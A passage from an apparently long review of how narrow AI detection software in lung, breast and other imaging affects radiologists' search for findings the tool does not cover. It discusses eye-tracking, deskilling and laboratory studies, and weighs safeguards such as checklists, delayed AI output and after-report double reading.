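Scans the AI did not flag are the closer parallel to non-target findings, since in both cases the AI does not prompt the reader. Radiologists agreed with the AI on 97% of these scans, and the rate of disagreement stayed at 2% to 3% throughout. Agreement this high could occur without deference. If most of the scans showed no clot, a radiologist who never looked at the AI's output would still agree with most of its negative results. The steady rate of disagreement gives no sign that radiologists came to trust the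 AI's negative results more, although the rate started so low that a fall would be hard to detect.

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. The software recorded how often each radiologist hovered a cursor over the alerts. Those who hovered over about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the AI's flags. Agreement was 81% both among those who hovered over few alerts and among those who hovered over many, so a manager who saw only rejection rates could not tell these two groups apart. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who hovered over few alerts mostly bypassed the tool, while those who hovered over many examined its flags closely and rejected more of them.

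All these results concern clots that radiologists were looking for. The researchers left out clots found on scans done for other reasons and did not measure whether radiologists reported other abnormalities more or less often over the five years of AI use.

### Whether skill fades

Using AI for a long time might also make doctors worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to outline suspicious growths on the live video. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after, when doctors used it only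 on some days.

Doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A fall of that size within three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the study was observational and other things changed too. Rosenbluth points out in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the doctors performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived, so they may have paid less attention to each one.

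Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies when they used the software, according to *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. That is higher than their unaided rate in the same months but lower than their rate before the software arrived. A loss of unaided skill may not fully explain the drop, since the software might be expected to make up for it. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could lower both rates.

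It is also possible that the doctors did lose skill and the software was not good enough to compensate. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials of this kind of software were promising, but that more recent studies in everyday practice have cast doubt on its benefit.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Romańczyk has said the team could not tell whether doctors saw less without AI or carried out the examination differently, according to another Czech report, Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*. The researchers did not test whether the effect was reversible. A doctor who has become less careful on days without the software might recover quickly, while one who can no longer recognise a flat polyp would need retraining.

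Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring signal for colonoscopy with AI. The evidence on lost skill is therefore mixed. The Polish result gives programmes a reason to measure unaided performance, but they should not treat the effect as established.

Colonoscopy also differs considerably from reading screening images. A doctor doing a colonoscopy decides where to point the camera and how long to look, so a change in technique can keep a polyp out of view, whereas a radiologist receives a finished scan. The Polish doctors were also looking for the same thing the software was built to find. The nearest equivalent in lung screening would be radiologists becoming worse at finding nodules without the software, which would matter when the software fails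 and the programme goes back to human reading.

Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, asks in Rosenbluth's article whether such losses matter, since new technology has often made old skills unnecessary. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who published an editorial alongside the Polish study, answers that AI is different because its performance can change over time and people have to supervise it. The answer is simpler for non-target findings, since a nodule tool does not replace the skill of spotting a breast mass.

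## What a narrow tool does to the search for other findings

A nodule tool could harm the rest of a reading even if it makes no mistakes about nodules. Its marks might hold the reader's attention, or the reader might stop searching too soon when a scan has no marks, and either could leave a breast mass unreported. The tool could also help by speeding up the work on nodules, which would leave the reader more time for everything else. To learn which effect occurs, researchers have to count the other abnormalities that readers report.

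### A direct test with perfect prompts

In a 2007 study, Berbaum and Caldwell had sixteen readers each go through 57 chest X-rays twice. About half of the X-rays already showed an abnormality. For one of the two readings, the researchers added a simulated nodule to each X-ray, along with a prompt pointing to it. Rather than use real software, they imitated a tool that never misses a nodule or raises a false alarm.

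The prompt was a white dot on a small printed copy of the X-ray on the answer sheet. Readers accepted or rejected the dot, then described anything else that looked abnormal. The instructions explicitly asked for other findings, so readers had no reason to think their only task was to assess the nodule.

Even so, readers did slightly worse on the other abnormalities when the nodule and its prompt were present. Their area under the ROC curve for those abnormalities was 0.68 without the nodule and 0.65 with it.

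By a rough calculation, that could lower the hit rate from about 27% to about 23%, assuming that readers' impressions follow two bell curves of equal width and the false-alarm rate stays at 10%. Readers would then leave about four more of every 100 such abnormalities unreported.

The evidence for the fall is only moderately strong. If the nodule and prompt had no effect, a fall this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. But the researchers tested only for a fall. Allowing for an equally large rise would double that probability, possibly to above the usual 5% cut-off.

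### Why the experiment cannot isolate the prompt

Four combinations of nodule and prompt are possible, and these readers saw two of them.

| | No added nodule | Added nodule |
|---|---|---|
| **No prompt** | ROC area 0.68 | Not tested with these readers |
| **Prompt** | Not tested | ROC area 0.65 |

The nodule and the prompt always appeared together, so either could have caused the fall. The nodule is an obvious possible cause, because satisfaction of search occurs without software.

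To isolate the prompts' effect, Berbaum and Caldwell compared their results with those of an earlier experiment that had added nodules but no prompts. The losses in the two experiments did not differ detectably (P = 0.52, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about half the time by chance alone). This result is only weak evidence that the prompts were harmless, because a loss of 0.03 is hard to measure in one experiment and a difference between two such losses is even harder to measure. If the earlier group was of similar size and its results varied as much, the prompts could have more than doubled the loss without producing a detectable difference. The prompts might also have had opposite effects that cancelled out, for example by holding readers' attention on the nodule while sparing them the work of finding it.

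In the comparison, readers reported more nodules with prompts than without (49 against 43), which suggests that the prompts helped readers find nodules. Readers also seemed more cautious about reporting other abnormalities when they had prompts, although this difference narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance (P = 0.052). Berbaum and Caldwell suggest that the caution may reflect less searching, but it may not. In the 2015 experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, added nodules made radiologists more cautious even without prompts, although they spent just as long looking at the images.

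The experiment also cannot show whether an unmarked image makes readers less likely to find other abnormalities. Readers knew that some X-rays would carry a dot, so the figure of 0.68 comes from X-rays on which an apparently working tool had marked nothing. They never read the same X-rays without a tool, so there is no figure to compare it with.

In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave estimates for eight broad groups of abnormality on each X-ray. The AI had a prediction for only two of those groups as a whole, and the main analysis covers those two. If radiologists judged the other six less accurately when the AI's predictions were on the screen, that would be good evidence that the tool harms the search for other findings.

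If their accuracy did not change, the result would be less informative, because the form asked about all eight groups for every patient. A radiologist who must answer a question about each group is less likely to forget one than a radiologist who writes a free-form report. In the breast-mass experiments, readers who had a checklist almost never missed the mass.

### Narrowed search or freed time

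People who worry about narrow tools and people who welcome them make opposite predictions about the rest of the image.

Prompts may narrow the search by leading readers to concentrate on the marks and look less carefully elsewhere. Conti and colleagues give an invented example in which the AI and the radiologist both identify a spiky mass in the left breast. Satisfied that they have found the main problem, the radiologist stops searching and misses a cluster of suspicious calcium specks in the right breast. If prompts do narrow the search, readers who use them should look at less of the image and report fewer findings that the tool did not mark.

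A narrow tool might help radiologists catch other findings by saving them time, but only if they spend that time on the same image. Suppose a radiologist takes four minutes to read a lung scan, including two looking for nodules, and software halves the time spent on nodules. The radiologist could use the spare minute to check the breasts, spine and kidneys, and should then miss less, or could move on to the next patient.

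Eye tracking can test parts of both predictions, because it records how long readers look and where.

### What eye tracking shows

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read with and without commercial AI that put each examination in a risk category and could mark suspicious regions, though the marks appeared only if the radiologist clicked a button.

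Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, ran a much smaller pilot study. Three radiologists looked for nodules on 180 chest X-rays, with and without boxes that imitated an AI tool's output. The boxes were in view from the start. The researchers placed them to mark 80% of the nodules and to wrongly mark 20% of the X-rays without one. The eye-tracking results cover only the X-rays on which a box correctly marked a nodule.

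| Measure | Mammograms, 12 radiologists (Gommers and colleagues) | Chest X-rays, 3 radiologists (Matsumoto and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per case | 29.4 seconds without AI, 30.8 with AI (could be chance) | 4.9 seconds longer with boxes |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds without AI, 5.4 with AI | 1.3 seconds longer with boxes |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | 3.4 seconds without AI, 3.8 with AI (could be chance) | 1.3 seconds shorter with boxes |
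| Share of the breast or lungs looked at | 11.1% without AI, 9.5% with AI | 10.5 percentage points higher with boxes |

The mammography result fits the narrowing prediction. With AI, radiologists looked at about a seventh less of the breast and spent longer on the cancers. (A coverage of 11% does not mean that they ignored the other 89%. The measure counts only the area close to where the eye rests, and people also see beyond it, though less sharply.)

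The marks seem to account for much of the change. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes the researchers' explanation that radiologists searched as usual at first and shifted their attention to the flagged regions only after clicking to show them. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports that radiologists looked over more of the breast before turning the marks on than afterwards. If the marks are responsible, a tool that shows them immediately might narrow the search more than this one did, although the study did not test that.

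Matsumoto and colleagues found the opposite. Their radiologists looked at more of the lungs when boxes were in view. The boxes seemed to help them find the nodule faster and then check the image more thoroughly.

But the pilot study's design alone could have produced this result. All three radiologists read the X-rays with boxes first, then without boxes at least two weeks later. By the second session they had practised the task on 180 cases, may have recognised some of the images, and were perhaps bored. Practised or bored people read faster and look at less, and the study cannot separate that effect from the effect of removing the boxes.

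The two studies also measured different things. Gommers and colleagues counted places where the eyes came to rest. Matsumoto and colleagues counted every part of the lungs that the gaze crossed, including parts the eyes may have passed over too fast to see anything. They told their radiologists to assess only the lungs, so their pilot study cannot show how boxes affect the search of the heart, ribs or spine.

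The averages hide a large difference among the three radiologists. One read each X-ray in about 5 seconds with boxes, against 13 to 15 seconds for the other two, and covered the smallest share of the lungs. That radiologist followed the boxes almost every time. On the 12 X-rays where a nodule had no box and there was no wrong box elsewhere, the fast reader found 2 nodules in the session with boxes and 8 in the session without. The other two radiologists found slightly more of these nodules in the session with boxes. With only three people and 12 images, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a programme could have a few readers who search little outside the boxes while its average hardly changes.

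Neither study provides much evidence that AI tools free up time. Reading took about as long with AI as without it in the mammography study, and longer with AI in the pilot study. Agarwal and colleagues also found similar reading times for radiologists with and without AI. AI may free up more time on lung CT, where a reader might otherwise have to find and measure a dozen nodules one by one, but none of these three studies used CT.

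### Whether looking less leads to missing more

Gommers and colleagues did not find that AI made radiologists miss more breast cancers. Radiologists using AI looked at less of the breast but were more accurate, with the area under their ROC curve rising from 0.93 to 0.97. Their sensitivity was 81.7% without AI and 87.2% with it, although that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also examined how radiologists missed cancers. Eye-tracking researchers usually sort such misses into three types. The radiologist never looks at the lesion in a search error, looks too briefly to recognise it in a recognition error, and looks for long enough but judges it harmless in a decision error. If a narrower search causes misses, search errors should become more common. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports no significant difference in any of the three types.

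That is reassuring about breast cancer, but the study was not a very sensitive test. The radiologists missed cancers in 165 readings without AI and 115 with it, and dividing those readings into three types leaves small groups. The lesions were also ones the tool was built to mark. When a mark leads the reader to the cancer, looking less at the rest of the breast hardly matters. It would matter for something the tool never marks, such as an enlarged lymph node in the armpit, but the study did not measure whether radiologists noticed such findings.

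The Nottingham study by Taib and colleagues is more concerning. With AI, readers' eyes came to rest slightly less often on cancers that the AI had left unmarked (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI), and readers found far fewer of those cancers. One change did not necessarily cause the other, since a reader who has already decided that a mammogram is normal may both look at it differently and report nothing.

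Readers can look at something without noticing it. Most of the radiologists who failed to report the gorilla had looked straight at it. A tool could therefore make readers miss more non-target findings without changing where they look, if it leads them to treat unmarked areas as unimportant. It could also make them look at less of the image without missing more, if they skip only areas where they would have found nothing. A drop in how much of the image readers look at is a warning sign, but a screening programme has to count missed findings to know whether readers are missing more.

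### How reliable marks make people stop early

Laboratory experiments with ordinary volunteers can show cause and effect more clearly, because researchers can decide at random who gets marks and how reliable they are. In Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, 163 volunteers searched for a letter T among Ls, on a grainy background designed to resemble breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into three groups:

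- One group saw no marks.
- A group with reliable marks saw a red circle on every display that contained a T. The circle was around the T in 75% of those displays and around an L in the rest.
- A group with unreliable marks also saw a circle on every display that contained a T, but it was around the T only 25% of the time.

In both groups with marks, half of the displays without a T had a circle around an L. Nobody told the volunteers how reliable the circles were.

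Reliable marks helped volunteers find more of the Ts overall, 78% compared with 63% for volunteers without marks. But when a reliable mark was around the wrong letter, they found only 42%. Unreliable marks caused no such loss, and volunteers who had them found 62% when the mark was in the wrong place.

Volunteers with reliable marks also gave up sooner. When a display had no T but had a circled L, they took 3.3 seconds to decide there was nothing to find, compared with 4.4 seconds for volunteers without marks on displays with no T. Moher and colleagues conclude that marks that are usually right lead people to stop searching early when a mark is wrong.

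Some of this was sensible, because volunteers had better reason to keep looking when the marks were unreliable. In every 300 displays with reliable marks, about 125 had the circle around an L, and 25 of those contained a T elsewhere. So once a volunteer saw that the circled letter was an L, the chance that the display contained a T fell from 33% to 20%. In the group with unreliable marks, that chance rose to about 43%, because the circle was usually wrong when there was a T to find. When the researchers asked volunteers about this difference, they had some sense of it.

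A nodule mark, whether right or wrong, barely changes the chance that a breast mass is present, so it does not justify ending the search for one early. If radiologists stop early because the tool is usually right about nodules, they are applying a habit that works for nodules to findings for which it does not work. The experiment suggests that this is possible, but it does not show that radiologists do it, because the Ts that volunteers missed were the same kind of target that the circles were meant to mark.

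The results also help interpret Berbaum and Caldwell's experiment, in which the prompts were always right. If reliable marks are the ones that make people stop early, perfect prompts should cause more early stopping than a real tool's prompts. But a real tool's false alarms take time to dismiss, which could harm the rest of the reading in another way.

Moher and colleagues also describe a 2012 experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe that tracked volunteers' eye movements while they searched a display for targets, aided by marks like those detection software makes. The volunteers looked at less of the display when marks were present. When a mark was in the wrong place, they were also more likely to miss a target elsewhere. But they did not answer faster, so they may have missed targets for some reason other than stopping early.

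Volunteers searching for letters on a home computer have no training and much less at stake than a radiologist. Moher and colleagues argue that experts and novices nevertheless search with the same human visual system, so it makes sense to study the mechanism in simple tasks. That is a fair reason to expect an effect in the same direction among radiologists, but not one of the same size.

### When the tool marks nothing

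Most of this research concerns marked images, but most screening images have no mark. In the invented lung programme of 1,000 people, the tool left 892 scans unmarked. Suppose it leaves the same proportion unmarked in a programme of 100,000 people, 500 of whom have a non-target finding that needs action. If these findings are equally common on marked and unmarked scans, about 446 are on unmarked scans and 54 on marked ones.

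If a mark lowered the share of findings noticed by 10 percentage points, reviewers would then miss about 5 more findings. If the absence of a mark lowered that share by only 2 points, they would miss about 9 more. A programme should therefore worry more about a small effect on unmarked images than about a large effect on marked ones.

Readers seem to speed up when a tool finds nothing suspicious. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports that radiologists in the mammography study spent less time on examinations that the AI rated low-risk and more on those it rated medium to high. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases.

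AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* shows one radiologist's eye movements on a cancer-free mammogram that the AI rated low-risk. The radiologist looked at 12.3% of the breast without AI and 9.2% with it. In a second example, a mammogram with cancer that the AI rated very high-risk, coverage fell by a similar proportion, from 8.5% to 6.3%. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they may not be typical, but they show that coverage can fall even when the AI rates a mammogram low-risk.

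The letter experiment points the same way. Volunteers with reliable marks were faster even on displays without a circle, taking 3.5 seconds compared with 4.4 for volunteers who never saw marks, so they had apparently become quicker in general. But displays without a circle never contained a T in this experiment, so the researchers could not measure whether the extra speed made volunteers miss anything.

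The effect may be stronger when targets are rare. Moher and colleagues cite an experiment by Russell and Kunar in which most of the data came from a task where only 2% of displays contained a target. People decided faster when a display had no mark than when it had a mark in the wrong place. Cancer is even rarer in screening. Jeremy Wolfe, whose laboratory ran the gorilla experiment, puts it at about 0.4% of women screened in North America, whereas half of the women in the mammography study had cancer. In an editorial that Hall quotes, he points out that people miss targets more often as they become rarer, and calls for tests of the AI in a real screening population.

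If the only goal is to find breast cancer, moving quickly through low-risk mammograms may be right. The AI did better alone than the radiologists did with its help, and Wolfe writes, in a passage AuntMinnie quotes, that they could have trusted it more. He suggests that a tool this good might even let radiologists skip a quarter or a third of cases. A programme that also relies on those radiologists to notice enlarged lymph nodes has to be more careful, because a low cancer score gives little information about the lymph nodes. The more readers trust the tool, the less time they may spend on images with abnormalities that only a human would find.

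None of these results shows that radiologists miss more non-target findings on unmarked images. A radiologist who knows that a tool covers only nodules may read the rest of an unmarked scan just as before. To test this, the same radiologists would have to read scans that have no nodule but have another abnormality, both with the tool on and with it off.

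## Choosing safeguards for the human check

Readers miss many non-target findings without AI, and a narrow tool might make them miss more. A programme can respond by changing when readers see the AI output, what they must check or how the output looks. It can also train readers, run software after they have written the report, or buy software that covers more conditions. Most research on these safeguards measured only how readers performed on the tool's own target, so a safeguard with good results may do nothing to help them notice a breast mass on a lung scan.

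### Showing the AI output after a first opinion

If readers search the whole image before they see the software's marks, the marks cannot shorten that search. Kunar and colleagues, cited by Moher and colleagues, suggest that over-reliance on wrong marks may be a central reason older detection software achieved so little in practice. Asking readers for a first opinion before showing them the marks should weaken that reliance.

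MASAI did part of this, but its radiologists knew the risk score before their first look, so a low score could reassure them. An independent first look requires hiding the score too. This is difficult when the score decides who reads the image, because a radiologist working through the single-reader list knows it contains no top-risk cases.

De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues (2012), in *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, had six readers, five of them trainees, look for nodules in 140 chest X-rays, first without the software and then with its marks. At the second look, readers could add findings or withdraw their own. The researchers also recalculated the results as if readers could only add findings. On the first half of the X-rays, sensitivity was 65% without the software, 66% with it when readers could add or withdraw findings, and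 69% with it when they could only add them. Specificity was 79%, 80% and 76%, respectively. All these differences could be due to chance.

An add-only rule makes sense for non-target findings. A reader has no reason to withdraw a reported breast mass because a nodule tool marked nothing, so a programme could forbid such withdrawals while still letting readers change their minds about nodules.

Readers may also become too attached to a first opinion. De Boo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the software made 59 correct marks on lung cancers that readers had overlooked, and the readers dismissed 46 of those marks. Attachment may not explain the dismissals, since the readers had little experience with the software and found it hard to tell its correct marks from its false ones.

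Neither study compared marks shown from the start with marks shown later, and neither counted findings other than nodules or lung cancers. The case for a first opinion therefore rests mainly on reasoning. Forming one also takes time. If a nodule tool could save one minute of a four-minute reading, requiring a full unaided search would lose that saving, which is about 17 hours per 1,000 scans.

### Instructions and checklists

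A general instruction to look at everything is easy to add, but the experiments on vague targets give little reason to think it helps much. A checklist names the findings to look for, and radiologists who had one in the breast-mass experiment almost never missed the mass.

*Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe, 2020) reports tests of three safeguards on volunteers. The task was the same as in the earlier laboratory searches, with three specific objects as the main targets and three categories standing in for incidental findings.

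| Safeguard | What volunteers did | Category objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | After every ten displays, they judged one boxed object, usually from a target category | About 30%, no better than without reminders |
| Two questions | They said whether a particular object was present, then whether a category object was | 35% |
| Full checklist | They answered yes or no for each of the six targets on every display | About 18% |

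The reminders failed even when volunteers had only one category to remember. Volunteers still missed 26% of the objects in that category, yet when a box pointed to one, they recognised it 98% of the time. They missed objects because they failed to find them while searching, not because they had forgotten the category or couldn't identify its members.

The two questions failed for a different reason. Volunteers spent a little over two seconds on the first and about one on the second. They reported a category object if they had already noticed one, but otherwise searched again only briefly. Reviewers may well respond the same way to a reporting form that ends with "any other findings?"

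Part of the improvement with the checklist may have come from category objects being more common in those displays. They appeared in 18% of the checklist displays but only 10% of the others, and people miss common things less often. The checklist probably helped too, because volunteers in the earlier laboratory study, who had no checklist, missed 23% of category objects even when these appeared in 25% of displays. But that comparison is between small groups of different people.

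Volunteers took about 8.5 seconds per display with the checklist, nearly three times as long as with the two questions. Nartker and colleagues point out that the effect in a clinic depends on whether the extra time is fixed or grows with the length of the reading. If it is fixed, six items at just under a second each would add about five seconds to a four-minute reading of a lung scan. If the checklist nearly tripled the reading time instead, the same scan would take more than ten minutes to read. The actual increase is probably between the two. Nartker and colleagues also expect clinicians to resist a list of everything that might appear in a lung or an abdomen, which is another reason to keep the list short.

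Two experiments with chest X-rays are less encouraging. In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (SOS stands for satisfaction of search), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) had 20 readers use a checklist on 57 X-rays, with and without an added nodule. With the checklist, the added nodule no longer reduced detection of other abnormalities. But the readers' ROC area for those abnormalities averaged 0.68, compared with 0.75 for an earlier group who had described their search aloud.

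Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, that gap means finding about 27% of the abnormalities instead of 37% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The gap does not show that the checklist did harm, because neither group read in the ordinary way. In Berbaum and Caldwell's later experiment with prompts, readers without a checklist also scored 0.68 on X-rays with no added nodule. The number of X-rays was the same. If the images were also the same, describing the search aloud may have helped more than the checklist hurt.

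In the 2006 study, readers had to turn away from the image to use the checklist. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, avoided this by having 20 radiologists work through the list aloud. Adding a nodule to the image still made them much more reluctant to report other abnormalities. A checklist can make a reader look at the kidneys, but the reader still has to decide whether a faint shadow there is worth reporting. A severity threshold for each finding may help more with that decision.

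Checklists have also had little success alongside AI. In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues (2024) asked 14 radiographers to interpret five bone and joint examinations with AI, then again with AI and a checklist that included things the AI could not consider. Correct diagnoses fell from 51 of 70 to 47. Three radiographers did worse and none did better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI was right about all five examinations, so the experiment could not show whether the checklist helps people catch the AI's errors.

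A better result comes from radiotherapy, where physicists check treatment plans produced by software. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, eight physicists caught 27 of 40 errors without a checklist and 35 of 40 with one. They always used the checklist second, so practice may have helped. In a follow-up with separate groups of trainees, those without the checklist caught 21 of 40 errors and those with it caught 21 of 30, a difference that could be due to chance. It is also easier to write a checklist for finding known kinds of error in a plan than for searching a scan.

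This evidence supports testing a short list of named findings with a required answer for each. A single box for "anything else" is unlikely to be enough.

### Changing what the tool displays

Tools that make many false marks waste readers' time and lose their trust. The software that De Boo and colleagues tested put 260 false marks on 140 X-rays and correctly marked 32 of the 56 nodules. Across all six readers, only 16 false marks led to a wrong finding, but the readers also dismissed 17% of the correct marks. De Boo and colleagues argue that fewer false marks would save time and help readers take the correct ones seriously.

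However, more reliable marks may lead readers to stop searching early when a mark is wrong, as volunteers did in the letter search by Moher and colleagues. But volunteers found more of the targets overall with reliable marks (78%) than with unreliable ones (67%), so making a tool less reliable would be a poor remedy. A programme that improves its marks should still check whether readers now search less of the image.

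Raising the threshold for a flag also leaves more images unmarked. In the invented lung programme of 1,000 people, halving the false flags would leave about 940 scans unmarked instead of 892. If readers hurry through unmarked scans, they would hurry through more of them. Lowering the threshold would leave fewer images unmarked but cause more false alarms.

Another option is to warn readers when the AI is unsure. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system presented at the 2026 RSNA conference. The system sorts the AI's predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone in which radiologists should rely on their own judgement. Sensitivity was 95% with this system (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity and ROC area did not differ significantly.

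The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, rose from 66.4% without AI to 94.6% with the new system. These figures don't apply to screening, because a value as low as 66.4% is possible only if about half of the cases had cancer. If 5 in 1,000 women had cancer, 99.7% of the negative results from a reader with 61.7% sensitivity and 75% specificity would already be correct. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger reader studies and tests in varied screening populations are needed.

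Uncertainty warnings could even make it harder for reviewers to catch findings the AI was not built to detect. Suppose a mammogram shows healthy breast tissue and enlarged lymph nodes in the armpit. The system might correctly label the AI's negative result for breast cancer as reliable, and a hurried reader might take that as a reason to move on before noticing the lymph nodes.

A display could instead state the tool's limits whenever the tool finds nothing, for example "No nodules detected. Breasts, kidneys and adrenal glands not assessed." This would add about a second per scan, but none of these studies tested it, and readers may stop noticing a sentence they see hundreds of times a week.

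Some displays give the AI's assessment only when the reader asks for it. De Boo and colleagues cite mammography research in which the reader picks a location and the software then gives the likelihood of cancer there, an approach they describe as very effective. Because the reader has to search first, such a display should be less likely to narrow the search than marks shown from the start, but that too needs testing on non-target findings.

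### Training and feedback

Training could teach readers what the tool cannot flag, how to judge its marks, or how to search the rest of the image.

De Boo and colleagues tested the second of these. They divided the X-rays into four sets, and after each set a researcher reviewed every case with the reader, covering the true location of any nodule, the software's marks and the reader's response. With the marks visible, readers' ROC area rose from 0.78 on the first two sets to 0.84 on the last two. Without them it rose just as much, from 0.76 to 0.82, and neither increase was statistically significant. Readers dismissed 16 correct marks in each half, so the feedback had not taught them which marks to believe.

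That was a small study of short-term feedback. De Boo and colleagues cite research on older software in which one day of training made readers of colon CT more sensitive, but slower and less specific. In mammography, sensitivity and specificity both rose after four weeks. All of this training concerned the software's target, and De Boo and colleagues excluded patients whose X-rays showed other significant disease.

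Little evidence supports the safeguards recommended for findings outside the tool's scope. Conti and colleagues recommend targeted training in cognitive bias, and *Errors in Radiology* recommends training radiologists to examine the whole image, including its edges. Both are reasonable, but most readers probably don't miss these findings for lack of knowledge. The radiologists who overlooked the breast mass could recognise one, and reminders did not help the volunteers find more category objects.

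Showing radiologists the findings they missed might work better than a lecture. They seldom learn that they overlooked a breast mass on a lung scan, so they have little chance to correct the habit. Staff would first have to spend time finding those misses.

### Holding the AI back until the report is written

A programme can hide the AI output until the reader has signed the report, then have someone review any disagreements between the two. The output cannot influence the first reading, so readers should miss non-target findings at the same rate as they would without AI. However, the AI cannot help with the first search, and the programme has to correct reports that doctors and patients may already have seen.

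Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues tested this arrangement on 25,104 past chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals (*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, 2024). One program analysed the image, another analysed the text of the report, and the system listed any disagreements. A radiologist employed by the manufacturer reviewed the list and passed the important misses to a radiologist at the hospital.

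| Step | X-rays | Share of all X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Software and report disagreed | 5,289 | 21.1% |
| Manufacturer's radiologist found an important miss | 47 | 0.2% |
| Hospital radiologist confirmed it | 35 | 0.1% |

The 35 confirmed misses were 25 lung nodules, 6 cases of air around the lung and 4 patches of dense lung tissue. Reviewers had to go through about 150 disagreements for each confirmed miss, but the manufacturer's radiologist spent only about three seconds on each disagreement and finished in under five hours.

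Radiologists may miss important findings on more than 0.1% of X-rays, because that figure counts only misses that the software detected and that a reviewer, working at three seconds per case, accepted. Topff and colleagues did not check the other 19,815 X-rays for misses. Only seven kinds of finding could trigger a review, among them nodules, rib fractures and misplaced medical devices, so if the radiologist overlooked anything else, nobody would have known.

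Researchers at Northwell Health, an American hospital network, ran a similar test during routine care and published the results in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* describes them. Software from the company Aidoc checked 3,856 CT scans of the head's blood vessels for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. The radiologists could not see its alerts. Specialists reviewed the scans on which the software and the radiologists disagreed.

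The published percentages imply the following counts:

| | Software found it | Software missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist found it** | 110 | 30 |
| **Radiologist missed it** | 55 | Unknown |

The radiologists found 140 of 195 known aneurysms (71.8%), and the software found 165 (84.6%). The software also flagged 101 findings that were not in the radiologists' reports. Reviewers confirmed 55 of these as aneurysms and judged the other 46 to be false alarms. Adding the 55 to the reports would have raised the number of aneurysms detected by 39%.

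Both percentages leave out the unknown number of aneurysms that neither the software nor the radiologists found. If their misses were independent, that number would be about 55 × 30 ÷ 110, or 15. It is probably higher, since tiny aneurysms are hard for both to detect. An after-report check can therefore reveal many misses and still understate how many remain.

The value of the check varied with the patients. Among people staying in hospital, the software found 18 more aneurysms and raised 7 false alarms. Among outpatients, it found 4 more aneurysms and raised a larger number of false alarms. People invited to screening are more like outpatients, so a screening programme should find fewer aneurysms for the same effort. Darik News' *Изкуственият интелект открива повече мозъчни аневризми при изследвания* adds that the study did not show whether finding more aneurysms improves patients' health.

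Both studies measured findings that the software was built to detect. For other findings, holding back a narrow tool helps only by keeping it from interfering with the reader, and even that benefit depends on readers not becoming careless because they know that software will check their work.

### Adding more software

A second narrow tool can detect one kind of finding that the first was not built to find. A lung screening programme could add the software that found unreported breast lesions on chest CT, or the model for adrenal abnormalities.

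*Worthwhile or Not?*, a 2025 study, tested aneurysm software on routine brain MRI scans, where any aneurysm would be an incidental finding. Specialists identified 71 possible aneurysms. The original reports had missed 67 of them, and the software found 63 of those 67. But the specialists rated only 14 of the 63 as certain and 15 as likely, and they thought the other 34 were unlikely to be aneurysms. Most were between 2 and 4 mm across, so the people running a programme would have to decide in advance whether they wanted to know about them.

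A second tool also has limits. In November 2026, Bracco (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared UPTUNITY | Aneurysm, which identifies suspected aneurysms on CT scans of the head's blood vessels. It is intended only for saccular (pouch-shaped) aneurysms larger than 3 mm. A human reader still has to look for smaller aneurysms, aneurysms of other shapes and every other abnormality on the scan. The announcement comes from the company itself and does not replace an independent test.

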